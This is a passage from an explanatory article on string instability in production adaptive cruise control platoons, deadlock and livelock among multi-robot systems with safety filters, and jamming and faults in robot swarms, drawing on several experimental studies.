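Platoons of production cars can therefore damp a disturbance if their gaps are long enough. At this setting, though, some cars kept more than four seconds behind the car ahead at 30 km/h, and the gaps varied less at higher speeds. This result is compatible with that of the American tests, because the longest headways in those tests were about two seconds, not counting the standstill gap, and the speeds were much higher.

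The second track had bends and slopes. The leader held a constant speed, and its cruise control did this well even where a downhill stretch turned uphill, but the cars behind did not. In one run at 30 km/h with short gaps, the slope caused a wave without any driver touching a brake. A car at the front of the line slowed to 26 km/h, and the last car slowed to almost 10 km/h.

Long gaps reduced the problem on this track but did not remove it. The median disturbance was still larger at the back than at the front, although most of the growth occurred in the first few cars. A slope affects every car directly, so each follower has to respond to the hill as well as to the car ahead. The long gaps also meant that some cars stopped detecting the car ahead in a bend and accelerated towards their set speed. Ciuffo and colleagues attributed this to the sensors' range and the shape of the road, and left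 these accelerations out of their analysis.

There were no crashes, but in several cases the driver or the automatic emergency brake intervened to prevent a possible one. Some interventions may have been overcautious, so the team also calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by its closing speed. Researchers put the boundary between safe and unsafe between 1.5 and 4 seconds. On the hilly track with short gaps, the last cars often fell below 4 seconds and sometimes below 1.5, although the leader had not braked. The team members, who were in the cars, were not confident that even expert drivers could have avoided a crash if the leader had braked harder.

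### Has any production system proved string stable?

One of the ten cars, a 2019 Toyota RAV4, may have been string stable on its own. When Ciuffo and colleagues compared each car's disturbance with that of the car directly ahead, the RAV4 seemed to reduce the disturbance on both tracks and at every setting they tried. They recommend further tests and do not treat this as a general result, because it may have depended on the car's place in the line. A Mercedes and a Mazda seemed to cause most of the amplification with long gaps on the hilly track, though this too may have depended on their places in the line.

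If later tests confirm the Toyota result, it will show that string stable ACC is possible in a production car. The difference between models suggests that much depends on how each manufacturer tunes its software. So far, the best evidence of damping comes from whole platoons on the flat track with long gaps. Other platoons have amplified disturbances. Ciuffo and colleagues cite an earlier Joint Research Centre test of five cars that was string unstable in all conditions, and an experiment by Knoop and colleagues (2019), who drove seven cars from four makes for almost 500 kilometres on public roads. That platoon became unstable when all the cars had ACC on, and the most dangerous moments came when the leader braked, accelerated and braked again.

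The seven cars in that experiment had Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Newer Level 2 systems can still fail to hold a steady speed. In *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues drove three recent Level 2 cars for about 3,000 kilometres in Germany in November 2023. The driver of one car noticed that it never settled at a constant speed behind another car, so the team had it follow a lead car that was using cruise control. Over 40 stretches, the following car's speed rose and fell by an average of 0.9 metres per second (about 3 km/h) either side of its mean, completing a cycle every 27 seconds.

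This was a fault in a single car, since it appeared even behind a leader that kept a steady speed. But when that car drove in the middle of the group, the car behind it did not damp the swings. The full-size sedan that Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues modeled would also have made the swings worse, because it amplifies oscillations with a period longer than 23 seconds.

According to a fuel model, the swings raised the faulty car's own consumption by only about 1 per cent. Donà and colleagues then simulated lines of ACC cars behind a leader with the same swings. The typical acceleration rose by half in a line of five cars and more than doubled in a line of 20. They acknowledge that this may exaggerate the problem, since real systems probably ignore some small changes in speed. The owner of such a car would have little reason to complain, because the fault mostly harms the traffic behind.

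Electric cars might do better, because their motors respond faster and they can slow down smoothly by recovering energy. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenACC, a public collection of the European test data, to compare ten electric and ten combustion cars that had followed similar lead cars with ACC on. The electric cars typically deviated from their cruising speed by 0.39 metres per second, and the combustion cars by 0.66. In a larger sample of 326 pairs of cars, electric followers spent 86 per cent less time with under one second to collision. But such moments were very rare for both types, and at a threshold of three seconds the electric cars did slightly worse.

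Smoother driving is not the same as string stability, and Geffen and colleagues did not measure whether a follower's swings were larger than those of the car ahead. Ciuffo and colleagues measured this and found no difference between electric and other cars; an electric car's quick motor does not shorten the sensor delay.

### Are people any better?

ACC could amplify disturbances and still improve traffic if human drivers amplify them more. Neither the American nor the Czech platoon test compared ACC with human drivers.

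Human drivers can produce stop-and-go waves even without a bottleneck. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues describe experiments by Sugiyama and colleagues, later repeated by Wu and colleagues, in which these waves formed as people drove around a ring road. A ring is a hard test because the first car follows the last one, so a disturbance never leaves the line and can keep growing lap after lap. Jiang and colleagues also saw jams form in a platoon of 51 human drivers that was not in a ring.

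Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, take a more favourable view of human drivers. They used an experiment in which 25 people drove in single file on a straight highway in Hefei, China. In the run they present in most detail, the leader averaged 39 km/h, and small changes in speed died away without forming a wave. They then kept the leader's recorded motion and replaced the 24 followers with simulated ACC cars, based on the model and constants of Gunter and colleagues. The simulated line developed six separate bands of slow traffic. In the calmest of four scenarios, the human drivers spent 0.3 per cent of the time below 5 km/h, compared with 36 per cent for the simulated cars. The simulated cars also used 4.7 times as much fuel.

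Their explanation is that a human driver with room to spare can let the gap shrink for a while instead of braking, so less of the disturbance reaches the next car. ACC keeps a nearly constant headway and has no such spare room. In a separate experiment, 11 drivers followed a lead car in 109 runs, and above roughly 24 km/h the longest gaps they left grew faster than their speed. The explanation agrees with the theory that extra room helps, but the researchers call it only a plausible mechanism.

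The comparison between people and machines is weaker than it looks, because the human platoon was real and the ACC platoon was simulated. Some of the simulated motion is hard to believe. The root-mean-square acceleration was between 3.2 and 8.5 metres per second squared, although the commands to the cars were limited to 3. Zhou and colleagues attribute the excess to hard braking in stop-and-go traffic, but 8 metres per second squared is close to a full emergency stop, and no real platoon would drive like that for a whole run. The simulated cars also averaged less than 30 km/h in three of the four scenarios, whereas the tests of the seven 2018 models all took place above 40 km/h. Four of those models cannot use ACC below that speed.

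The human drivers did not always damp disturbances either. Zhou and colleagues chose four scenarios from the same human experiment, ranging from smooth driving to "strongly amplified oscillation". The study is good evidence that a long line of people can drive smoothly under some conditions, but it does not show how often they do, or how 24 real ACC cars would have behaved behind the same leader.

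A more direct comparison comes from the hilly track in Hungary, where Ciuffo and colleagues also had people drive the cars without ACC. They calculated how much energy each car needed at its wheels. A car that keeps slowing down and speeding up needs more, so this energy partly reflects how much a disturbance has grown. The table shows the average extra energy for the five cars behind the leader.

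| Speed | Human drivers | ACC, longest gap | ACC, shortest gap | ACC, mostly short gaps with some long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14% | 10% | 29% | 20% |
| 50 km/h | 17% | 22% | 29% | 22% |
| 60 km/h | 11% | 2% | 24% | 19% |

Human drivers did better than ACC at its shortest gap setting at all three speeds, but ACC at its longest setting did better than they did at two of the three. The results varied considerably between runs. The drivers may also have driven better than usual, because they had been told to be neither aggressive nor passive and were warned by radio of danger ahead. Still, the table suggests that the size of the gap matters at least as much as whether a person or ACC controls the speed.

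A single car can also stabilize the traffic around it. In an experiment by Stern and colleagues, described by Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, one autonomous car joined 20 human drivers on a ring road and removed their stop-and-go waves. Its controller was designed to do this, so the result provides little evidence about the ACC systems on sale. But it shows that traffic can become stable without replacing every driver or car.

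### Longer gaps

The simplest remedy is a button, already in the car, that sets the following distance. Shi and Li tested its effect on two Lincoln MKZs, from 2016 and 2017, which offered four gap settings. They first ran 80 tests on a public road in Florida with one Lincoln following the other. They then put both behind a third car, which alternated between 55 and 50 mph in cycles of 18 to 26 seconds.

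At the shortest gap setting, the last car's speed swings were on average 1.47 times the leader's. This ratio fell with each longer setting, reaching 1.18 at the longest. The Lincolns were therefore string unstable at all four settings.

Shi and Li calculated that these cars would need a gap of 4.1 to 5.4 seconds to be string stable. The cars' actual settings gave gaps of about 1.0 to 2.4 seconds. At 55 mph, a 4.5-second gap is 110 metres, and a full lane would carry about 770 cars an hour, compared with 2,900 at the shortest setting. The true requirement may be lower, because their model assumes that a car reacts only to its gap and speed, and not to the difference between its speed and that of the car ahead. Adding a response to that difference hardly improved the fit to their data, but a car that does respond to it needs a shorter gap to be stable.

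Short gaps do not always carry the most traffic. On the flat track in Hungary, only the platoons with short gaps could match the flow of human traffic, at around 2,000 cars an hour. But after the leader slowed from 40 to 20 km/h, these cars recovered slowly and left large spaces between them. Their flow was 407 cars an hour lower while accelerating than while braking. The loss was 106 with medium gaps and 4 with long gaps. Medium gaps therefore carried the most traffic during the recovery from large disturbances. Although long gaps lost almost no flow, they consistently carried the least traffic.

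Mixing gap settings may be a reasonable compromise. Ciuffo and colleagues set one or two cars in the middle of a short-gap platoon to the longest gap. In four comparisons on the hilly track, this reduced the whole platoon's energy use by 6 to 10 per cent. The cars further back, whose settings were unchanged, saved the most, between 8 and 23 per cent.

### Radio links

In 2014, Milanés and Shladover tested radio links between four real cars. According to Ciuffo and colleagues' summary of the experiment, several cars in a row with production ACC could not achieve string stability even when the leader changed speed only mildly. A controller that also used messages from other cars solved the problem. This shows that a fix is technically possible, but the controller was an experimental system in equipped test cars, not a commercial product.

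AA4CC points out that a radio link only becomes useful once a large share of the cars on the road have one, so few drivers would benefit at first. *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2022) lists further obstacles, including missing standards, data privacy, the availability of infrastructure and cyberattacks.

### Radar that detects two cars ahead

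Drivers often get an early warning without a radio by watching the brake lights of cars further ahead. Radar can also detect the second car ahead, even when the one in between blocks the view, because part of its signal reaches the second car by reflection.

Donà and colleagues found that a 2021 Tesla Model 3 uses this information. In one test at 110 km/h, the first of three cars braked and the middle one reacted very late. The Tesla at the back had already begun to slow down, although the first car was not in its direct line of sight.

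To estimate the effect on traffic, they added a second correction to a standard ACC model, so that the car also responds to the position and speed of the second car ahead, with half the weight it gives the first. For a typical set of constants, this made an unstable controller stable. Alternatively, the car could keep its original level of stability and shorten its headway from 1.75 to about 1.05 seconds. In simulated platoons of 15 cars with varied settings, the last car's disturbance was no larger than the leader's only once about 60 per cent of the cars had the new controller.

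These calculated results may be optimistic for existing cars, because Donà and colleagues assumed fairly responsive controllers. In ten of the 14 fits to the 2018 models, the car's reaction to differences in speed was weaker than in any of these simulations.

A later test of a production car found a much smaller benefit for traffic. The Joint Research Centre reported in *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* (2024) that the car reacted to one additional vehicle beyond the one directly ahead. This improved string stability by only about 10 per cent but doubled the minimum time to collision. The researchers concluded that the manufacturer had designed the feature mainly for safety.

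### Why manufacturers may still prefer short gaps

Manufacturers have similar reasons to keep following distances short. Shi and Li suggest that a gap long enough for string stability would annoy drivers, partly because other cars would keep moving into it. A buyer notices this on the first trip but would hardly notice the car slowing by 7 mph when the one ahead slows by 6. The drivers most affected by that extra slowing are several cars back and have no say in the purchase.

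This is an inference from the measured settings, since the manufacturers have not explained their choices. AA4CC gives a related explanation, that carmakers currently emphasise the comfort of the individual vehicle, which may conflict with string stability. It leaves open whether sensor delays would keep manufacturers from reaching the stability that is possible in theory, even if they tried. A stable setting also helps only if drivers use it, and a driver who is tired of being overtaken can switch back to the shortest gap.

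## Why do robots built never to collide come to a standstill?

The cars in a platoon all travel the same way, but robots in a warehouse cross one another's paths or meet head-on. Designers often give each robot a simple controller that drives it towards its goal, and add a safety filter to prevent collisions. The filter can prevent every collision and still leave two robots stuck facing each other indefinitely.

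### How a safety filter works

In *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, Grover, Liu and Sycara analyse a common type of filter for robots that can move in any direction and change velocity instantly. Each robot's intended velocity points at its goal and is proportional to the remaining distance. The filter changes this velocity only if the robot would otherwise approach another robot too quickly.

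The limit comes from a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the robots are safe and zero at the edge of safety. For two robots a distance D apart, with a minimum distance d, it is

h = D² − d²

The robots must be able to approach each other, so h may fall, but only at a limited rate:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the positive constant γ. As h gets closer to zero it has to fall more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. If the robots approach each other at a closing speed c, then D² falls at the rate 2Dc, and the condition becomes

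c ≤ γ (D² − d²) / (2D)

Each robot gets half of this allowance, so it can keep to its own limit without information about the other's plans. The filter selects the velocity within the limit that is nearest to the intended one. With one neighbour, it reduces the part of the velocity that points at the neighbour and leaves the sideways part unchanged. With several neighbours there are several limits, and the filter finds the smallest correction that satisfies them all by solving an optimisation problem called a quadratic program.

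### Two robots on a line

Suppose one robot starts at −2 metres on a line with its goal at +3, and another starts at +2 with its goal at −3. The minimum distance is 1 metre. Let each robot's intended speed, in metres per second, equal its distance from its goal in metres, and let γ be 1 per second. The formula then gives these values:

| Time | Gap | Intended speed of each robot | Speed the filter allows |
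|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 m | 5 m/s | 0.94 m/s |
| 1.6 s | 2 m | 4 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 4.3 s | 1.1 m | 3.55 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Never quite reached | 1 m | 3.5 m/s | 0 |

The robots approach −0.5 and +0.5 ever more slowly. After ten seconds, each is within a fifth of a millimetre of its final position and 3.5 metres from its goal. Neither has broken a rule, because the gap has always been more than 1 metre and both speeds have stayed within the limit. Either robot alone would have driven straight to its goal, so this deadlock is an interaction failure.

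Driving one robot harder towards its goal does not prevent deadlock. Grover and colleagues prove that two robots in this arrangement always deadlock if each robot's goal lies beyond the other's starting point, however strong their controllers are. The robot with the stronger controller may reach its speed limit earlier, but from then on the limit depends only on the gap between the robots.

The robots do get past each other if each robot and its goal are shifted 10 centimetres to that robot's left. The line between the robots then no longer points exactly at the goals, so each intended velocity has a small sideways part, which the filter leaves unchanged. As the robots move sideways, the line between them turns further and the sideways part grows. With the same constants, the robots are side by side after about 1.5 seconds and then continue to their goals. An offset of one millimetre would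 also be enough, but the robots would take about 2.8 seconds to draw level.

### A balance between the goal and the constraints

Grover and colleagues describe deadlock as a balance of forces. In the example, the goal pulls each robot forwards with a strength of 3.5, and the safety constraint pushes it back equally hard. The forces are an analogy, since the robots do not touch, but the mathematics has the same form. Each constraint in the quadratic program has a Lagrange multiplier, a number that is zero when the constraint has no effect and otherwise acts like the stiffness of a spring between two robots. A robot is in deadlock when the springs exactly cancel the pull of its goal.

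This balance can occur only where robots are about to come closer than the minimum distance, because a robot further than that from all the others would have no spring pushing on it and would move towards its goal. A larger safety margin therefore does not prevent deadlock. With a minimum distance of 2 metres, the robots in the example would stop at −1 and +1.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems*, had already found the same balance for robots that control their acceleration and cannot change velocity instantly. They also proved that, for two robots, the set of deadlock positions has measure zero, because both robots and both goals have to lie on one line. A position chosen at random would almost certainly not be in that set. This result does not establish how many starting positions lead into a deadlock, a question the paper left open.

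### Three robots and more

Three robots can get stuck more firmly. Grover and colleagues place them at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each with its goal on the opposite side. They prove that robots with identical controllers then stop in a smaller triangle whose sides equal the minimum distance. In any deadlock of three robots, either all three pairs are at the minimum distance or exactly two are, with one robot between the others.

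In the two-robot deadlock, each robot's goal must lie exactly behind the other robot. In the triangle, the forces can balance when a robot's goal lies in any direction between its two neighbours, a range of 60 degrees. A slight change of direction doesn't free the robot, because a step to either side would bring it closer to one neighbour.

Experiments by Grover and colleagues with small wheeled Khepera robots fit this difference. Two robots deadlocked only when perfectly aligned. Sensor noise made this alignment so hard to arrange that the team had to start the test from an artificial deadlock. Three robots did deadlock while running the filter, and someone had to intervene.

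For larger groups, the analysis shows that every robot in a complete deadlock is at the minimum distance from at least one other. The number of possible contact patterns grows very quickly, from one for two robots to four for three and 18 for four. For N robots there are at least (N+1)(N−1)!/2 patterns, which means at least about two million for ten robots. Designing a separate escape for every pattern is therefore impractical.

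### Rotating out of a deadlock

Grover and colleagues design a way out of deadlock for two and three robots. Each robot runs the usual filter until it has almost stopped while still far from its goal, which indicates a deadlock. A second controller then rotates the group around its centre, keeping the distances between the robots constant. In the example, the robots at −0.5 and +0.5 swap places after half a turn. They can then switch back to their original controllers and drive apart to their goals.

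The proof for two robots shows that the distance between them never shrinks after the rotation, so they can't fall back into the same deadlock. The 2019 version also requires the goals to be further apart than the minimum distance and the controllers to approach them without overshooting. The extension to three robots is treated as simple, but the method handles only the triangle, the one three-robot deadlock observed. Groups of four or more were left for later work. The rotation also needs free space around the robots, which a narrow warehouse aisle may not have.

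### Livelock and shared responsibility

Grover and colleagues saw no livelock in their simulations of the filter. Livelock is better known among robots that avoid each other by dodging, since they can keep choosing the same side, like the two people in the corridor. Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, calls this a reciprocal dance and warns that it can end in a collision if the agents have inertia. A car that has begun to swerve can't change direction at once the way a pedestrian can.

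Robots can also alternate between dodging and not dodging. An early method computes a velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that would cause a collision if the other robot kept its current velocity. Suppose two robots need a difference of 0.2 metres per second between their sideways speeds to pass safely. Each assumes that the other will continue straight, so they move aside in opposite directions at 0.2 metres per second each, which is twice the difference they need. At the next step, each robot detects that the other's dodge is sufficient by itself, so both return to their original courses and are again on course to collide.

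Reciprocal velocity obstacles reduce this problem by making each robot responsible for half of the avoidance, as *Velocity Obstacle for Polytopic Collision Avoidance for Distributed Multi-robot Systems* (2023) explains. *NH-TTC* (2019) achieves a similar effect by moving each robot's control only halfway from its previous value to the new best one. In the example, both robots now move aside at 0.1, and neither turns back at the next step because each still needs to move at that speed.

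This works only if the robots choose compatible sides. The 2023 paper notes that researchers proposed a hybrid version to remove the remaining dances. Another successor, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), has been proven to let any number of robots move smoothly and avoid collisions, according to *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014). But that paper hypothesizes that uncertain sensing can bring the dances back. *Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (2025) notes that reciprocal velocity obstacles assume perfect knowledge of the other agents' positions, sizes and velocities.

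Preventing livelock does not prevent deadlock either. Grover and colleagues cite simulations by Douthwaite and colleagues in which variants of the velocity obstacle method deadlocked in symmetric situations.

### What the usual remedies guarantee

Deadlock and livelock persist because nothing determines which robot goes first or on which side it passes. Most remedies add a way to determine this.

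| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand bias | Two robots that meet head-on dodge to opposite sides, if there is room | A shared convention and free space on the right; no general guarantee for groups |
| Priorities | A clear order of passage, if the ranking has no ties or cycles | Agreement on the ranking; long waits for robots at the bottom |
| Random perturbation | Nothing, though it often separates two robots | Detours, and the deadlock may return |
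| Central planning | Routes and timings that bring every robot to its goal, if they exist and the planner searches completely | Communication, much computation for large groups, and reliance on one planner |

A right-hand bias adds little overhead because it needs no messages. For two robots, it has the same effect as the 10-centimetre offset in the example. Once three robots had formed the triangle, a bias of less than 30 degrees would have no effect, because each robot's intended direction would still lie between its two neighbours. The bias might work if it began earlier and steered the robots round one another before they closed up, like cars on a roundabout.

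Grover and colleagues reject random perturbations because the filter that caused the deadlock takes over again afterwards and may cause another. A random push added after the filter can also bring robots closer than the minimum distance. Adding the push to the intended velocity before the filter avoids that danger, but the filter may then cancel it, as it would cancel a small push in the triangle.

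Priorities and planning usually require robots to exchange information. According to Grover and colleagues, Jäger and Nebel proposed in 2001 that robots avoid collisions by adding waiting times to their planned paths, and resolve deadlocks by planning alternative routes until one works. Duhaut and colleagues, who combined random moves with priorities, argued in 2007 that robots cannot avoid deadlock without sharing some information about the overall situation. A single planner can set the order for all the robots, but if it fails, they all lose their instructions at once, which would be a common-cause failure like the loss of a platoon's radio network.

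### Filters that also settle who goes first

Two papers from late 2026 build the order of passage into the controller. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) uses a central controller for robots that cross a shared area on fixed, straight corridors. Its yielding matrix is a table of numbers for how strongly each robot should give way to each of the others. The controller minimises a cost that includes these preferences, so they influence the order without fixing it.

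Rostomyan and colleagues prove that a complete standstill is impossible under two main conditions. Each robot's own controller must command it to accelerate whenever all the robots have stopped, and at least one robot must have precedence over every other. The proof covers any number of robots, but it does not address livelock, and it defines deadlock as a standstill before any robot has cleared the crossing. After the first robot has left, those still waiting would need a similar order of precedence among themselves.

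The simulation included only two robots, which started 30 metres from the centre with an intended speed of 3 metres per second. The robot with precedence crossed first, and swapping the preferences reversed the order. When the robot with precedence made an emergency stop 10 metres before the centre, the other one went first, which a rigid priority rule would not have allowed. Each computation took the controller 1.4 milliseconds on average.

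The order can also emerge without a central controller. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, let each robot measure the positions and velocities of its neighbours and adjust only its speed along a given path. The robot predicts who will reach each crossing point first. It stores its tendency to speed up or slow down in a number z, which changes according to

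τ · dz/dt = −ρz + tanh(a·e)

A positive z makes the robot speed up and a negative z makes it slow down. The evidence e is positive if the robot is likely to arrive first and negative if it is likely to arrive second, and it is larger for more serious conflicts. The factor a sets how strongly the robot responds to the evidence, τ sets how fast z changes, and the term −ρz returns the robot to its normal speed once the conflict has passed.

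If all the robots would arrive at the same time, e is zero and nothing favors any one of them going first. The controller makes this tie unstable. If one robot gets slightly ahead, its z rises and it speeds up, which increases its lead and the evidence that it should go first. The strength of this effect of z on e is λ. A small lead grows if aλ is larger than ρ and dies out otherwise. Sinhmar and colleagues choose the constants so that a serious conflict pushes aλ above ρ, while a mild one leaves the robots at their normal speed.

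In 250 simulated runs of the method, 50 each with 4, 8, 12, 24 and 32 robots, every robot reached its goal and no pair came closer than the safety distance. The best competing method, LivePoint, did clearly worse, and its success rate fell as the groups grew. ORCA and two versions of the barrier-function filter did worse still, and their smallest separations were on average below the safety distance. These results do not refute the proofs behind those methods, because the simulated robots steered like cars, whereas the simplest proofs assume that a robot can switch instantly to any velocity.

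The team also ran six TurtleBots, small wheeled robots, with no communication between them. Each robot's starting position differed by only 0.8 to 2.5 centimetres between two runs, yet one robot crossed first in one run and last in the other. The method guarantees that some order will form, but an operator cannot easily predict which one.

Sinhmar and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, all conflicts end in finite time without collision, deadlock or livelock. One condition excludes head-on meetings, which they leave to a separate path planner. The two robots on a line would therefore still need another remedy, because they can't get past each other by changing speed alone. The proof also requires that all the robots cooperate and use the same controller, and that some small asymmetry exists to break a tie. These restrictions probably explain why the result doesn't contradict the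 older claim by Duhaut and colleagues that robots need shared information.

### Safe, stationary and in the way

In the filter that Grover and colleagues analyse, the minimum distance is a hard constraint, while the goal only determines which of the allowed velocities is best. A proof that the robots never collide therefore does not show whether they reach their goals.

Progress needs its own precisely worded requirement. In the two-robot example, the robots never stop completely, so a rule that every robot must keep moving would not catch the deadlock. The 100-second rule for the coat-storage robots also needs a minimum distance or speed to be useful. A robot could still satisfy that rule by driving back and forth, so a test for livelock has to measure progress towards the goal. A filter that passes with a few robots may fail in a crowd, because some jams appear only above a certain density.

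Stopping can itself be a hazard, as it was when robotaxis blocked one another in the street. In Rostomyan and colleagues' work, if a robot fails inside the crossing, the next one stops at the edge. This prevents a collision but closes the crossing until someone removes the broken robot.

Designers can add a constraint that forbids robots from standing in certain places, but it may conflict with the minimum distance between robots. For example, if a robot must leave a doorway while others are waiting close by on both sides, no velocity would satisfy both rules, so the designer has to decide in advance which one may be broken. Rostomyan and colleagues note that an earlier method braked the robots whenever its safety constraints became impossible to satisfy, and that this braking could itself cause a deadlock.

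## Does adding robots make a swarm more reliable?

Robot swarms have a reputation for robustness because they contain many interchangeable members. Suppose each robot has a 10 per cent chance of failing during a task, and any one working robot can finish it. A swarm of N robots then fails only if all of them fail, so

reliability = 1 − 0.1^N

and a swarm of ten would fail once in ten billion tasks. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, noted that researchers often asserted such robustness but less often backed it with analysis. They rejected this kind of formula for their own swarm, in which a single robot cannot produce the group's behaviour. The formula also leaves out the harm that robots can do to one another. Working robots can get in each other's way, and a broken one can hold back the rest.

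### When working robots jam

*Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives* (Liu, Werfel and colleagues, 2026) studies crowding with simulated robots that follow simple rules. Each robot heads for a randomly placed goal and receives a new one when it arrives. It stops moving forward whenever it senses another robot in the 120-degree cone in front of it, but it can still turn on the spot. It travels in short steps and picks a heading for each step from a normal distribution centred on the direction of its goal. The standard deviation, σ, is the noise. With a σ of 30 degrees, about two-thirds of the headings lie within 30 degrees of the goal.

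Without noise, robots that meet stay stuck in small clusters, like the two and three robots in the deadlocks described earlier. A little noise breaks up the smallest and most irregular clusters, but larger, rounder ones persist. With somewhat more noise, nearly all the robots end up in one big jam. Liu and colleagues call this the jammed phase, in which almost no robot reaches a goal in the long run. Above a critical noise level, the big jam dissolves and blocked robots soon get free. This is the dilute phase. Every robot in a jam is following its rule and would reach its goals if it were alone, so the jam is an interaction failure.

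Noise strongly affects how long two robots that meet head-on stay stuck. At least one has to turn by more than 60 degrees to clear its cone. If each picks a new heading about once a second, the team's formula gives an average wait of about five hours when σ is 14 degrees, 14 seconds when it is 29 degrees, and two seconds when it is 57 degrees.

Noise also makes the robots' paths longer. A step that points an angle θ away from the goal brings the robot closer by only cos θ times the length of the step. The average of cos θ over the normal distribution is e^(−σ²/2), with σ in radians, so the path becomes longer by the factor

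e^(σ²/2)

This is 1.13 at 29 degrees, 1.65 at 57 degrees and 7.4 at 115 degrees, although the approximation holds well only for short steps and moderate noise. Once there is enough noise to dissolve the jams, more noise only lengthens the paths. The team as a whole therefore reaches the most goals per second when noise is just above the critical level.

### A worked case with 64 robots

Liu and colleagues estimate the critical noise by imagining that all the robots except one are in a single round jam. The noise is critical when the free robot takes as long, on average, to run into the jam as it would take to get out.

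In one example, 64 robots move around a square arena 40 metres wide, and a robot that leaves on one side re-enters on the other. Each travels at 0.5 metres per second, in steps of about half a metre, and detects others up to 2 metres ahead. A straight trip to a goal averages 15.3 metres and takes 31 seconds. The jam covers about an eighth of the arena, so the free robot runs into it roughly once every eight trips, or every 244 seconds.

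To get out, the robot has to travel about a quarter of the way round the jam, which is 12.6 metres or 25 seconds. It can take a step only if its new heading points more than 105 degrees away from its goal on the free side. If the probability of such a heading is P, getting out takes 25/P seconds. Noise lengthens both journeys by the same factor, which cancels, so the two times are equal when

25 / P = 244, or P ≈ 0.10

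A normally distributed heading has this probability of falling more than 1.26 standard deviations to one side of its mean, so the critical noise is 105/1.26, or about 83 degrees.

At that level, a path is 2.9 times as long as a straight line and takes 88 seconds. On the way, the robot is blocked about 23 times for 1.4 seconds each, which adds 32 seconds. The team as a whole reaches 64/119, or 0.54, goals per second. If the robots could pass through one another and drive straight, they would reach 2.1. The same formulas give these results for other team sizes in the same arena:

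| Robots | Critical noise | Path length compared with a straight line | Time per goal for each robot | Goals per second for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47° | 1.4 | 50 s | 0.32 |
| 32 | 59° | 1.7 | 64 s | 0.50 |
| 48 | 70° | 2.1 | 85 s | 0.57 |
| 64 | 83° | 2.9 | 119 s | 0.54 |

The best team has about 50 robots, and beyond that each additional robot reduces the total. The predicted optimum was close to the one in Liu and colleagues' simulations of teams of 16 to 256 robots. The formulas fail for the largest teams, partly because they account only for robots blocking each other in pairs. They also somewhat overestimate the critical noise.

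The best noise setting is right next to the jammed phase. If an operator sets the noise to 70 degrees for a team of 48 robots and later adds 16 more without changing the noise, the formulas predict that the larger team will be in the jammed phase.

### Real robots and a central planner

The researchers repeated the experiment with Alphabots, two-wheeled robots 11 centimetres across, whose goals lay in a square 1.2 metres wide. The trials took place at Eindhoven University of Technology, according to Harvard SEAS's *Too many cooks or too many robots*. Group sizes included 5 and 20 robots, and the researchers ran six five-minute trials for each combination of group size and noise.

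The real robots reacted more slowly than the simulated ones, and their speed changed as their batteries ran down, but they showed the same pattern, with a peak that moved to higher noise as the arena became more crowded. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations matched to the real robots' speed and range. The best tested noise level was the same in these simulations as in the trials for every team size except five robots, where it was 0.5 radians in the trials and 0.75 in the simulations, with no level tested in between.

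An overhead camera tracked each robot's position and whether its cone was occupied, and sent both to the robot about seven times a second. The trials therefore tested the movement rule but not the robots' ability to sense one another. A camera failure would also have affected every robot at once.

In further simulations, Liu and colleagues compared their rule with two alternatives. In the first, a robot drives straight towards its goal and picks a completely random direction only when something blocks it. These robots reached roughly twice as many goals as robots following the original rule. The second was a central planner that plans routes one at a time, so that each avoids those already planned. In sparse arenas, the planner did hardly better than the first alternative, but its best result was more than three times as many goals as the first alternative's best.

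The planner needed far more computing, and the rule with occasional random turns reached 80 times as many goals for the same computing time. Harvard SEAS concludes that simple local rules may be enough up to certain densities. Whether they are enough for a warehouse depends on costs, because an operator who pays for robots and floor space might buy more computing to triple the output.

### Averages that hide a collapse

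An average over many runs can make a crowded swarm look more dependable than it is. Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, simulated a planned clothing warehouse in which thousands of robots hang from a grid of rails. They ran each setting 96 times. Throughput rose in proportion to the number of robots entering, up to about 10,000 per hour. Above that rate, some runs continued at full performance while others dropped to almost no throughput, with few in between. At still higher rates, every run collapsed.

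The same split appeared in two smaller tasks. When simulated robots pushed objects towards a target, groups of about six did best, and with ten or more the runs divided into successes and failures. In the other task, swarms moving towards a light were fastest with about 15 robots, but at that size and above, some barely moved because their robots were constantly avoiding one another.

In these cases, hardly any run performs close to the average. A swarm may also work well for a long time before it jams. Kuckling and colleagues speculate that real systems tuned for maximum output may be living on "borrowed time", though their only evidence is from simulations and mathematical models. In one of the models, the same number of robots can settle into either a good or a bad state, so removing a few robots after a jam might not restore the flow.

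### A broken robot that anchors the swarm

Faults are a separate problem from crowding. Winfield and Nembrini studied faults in the radio-connected swarm described at the start, using failure mode and effect analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. They considered six faults and five group behaviours, such as staying together or moving towards a target.

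Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the group and nine had minor effects, such as a robot without a radio wandering off. The other six had the serious effect described earlier, in which a robot that cannot travel but still has a working radio anchors the swarm. Failed motors could cause this, as could a fault in the control software in the worst case. Anchoring mattered only when the swarm had to go somewhere, since a stationary robot can still help relay messages. These conclusions assume that fewer than about 5 per cent of the robots are faulty.

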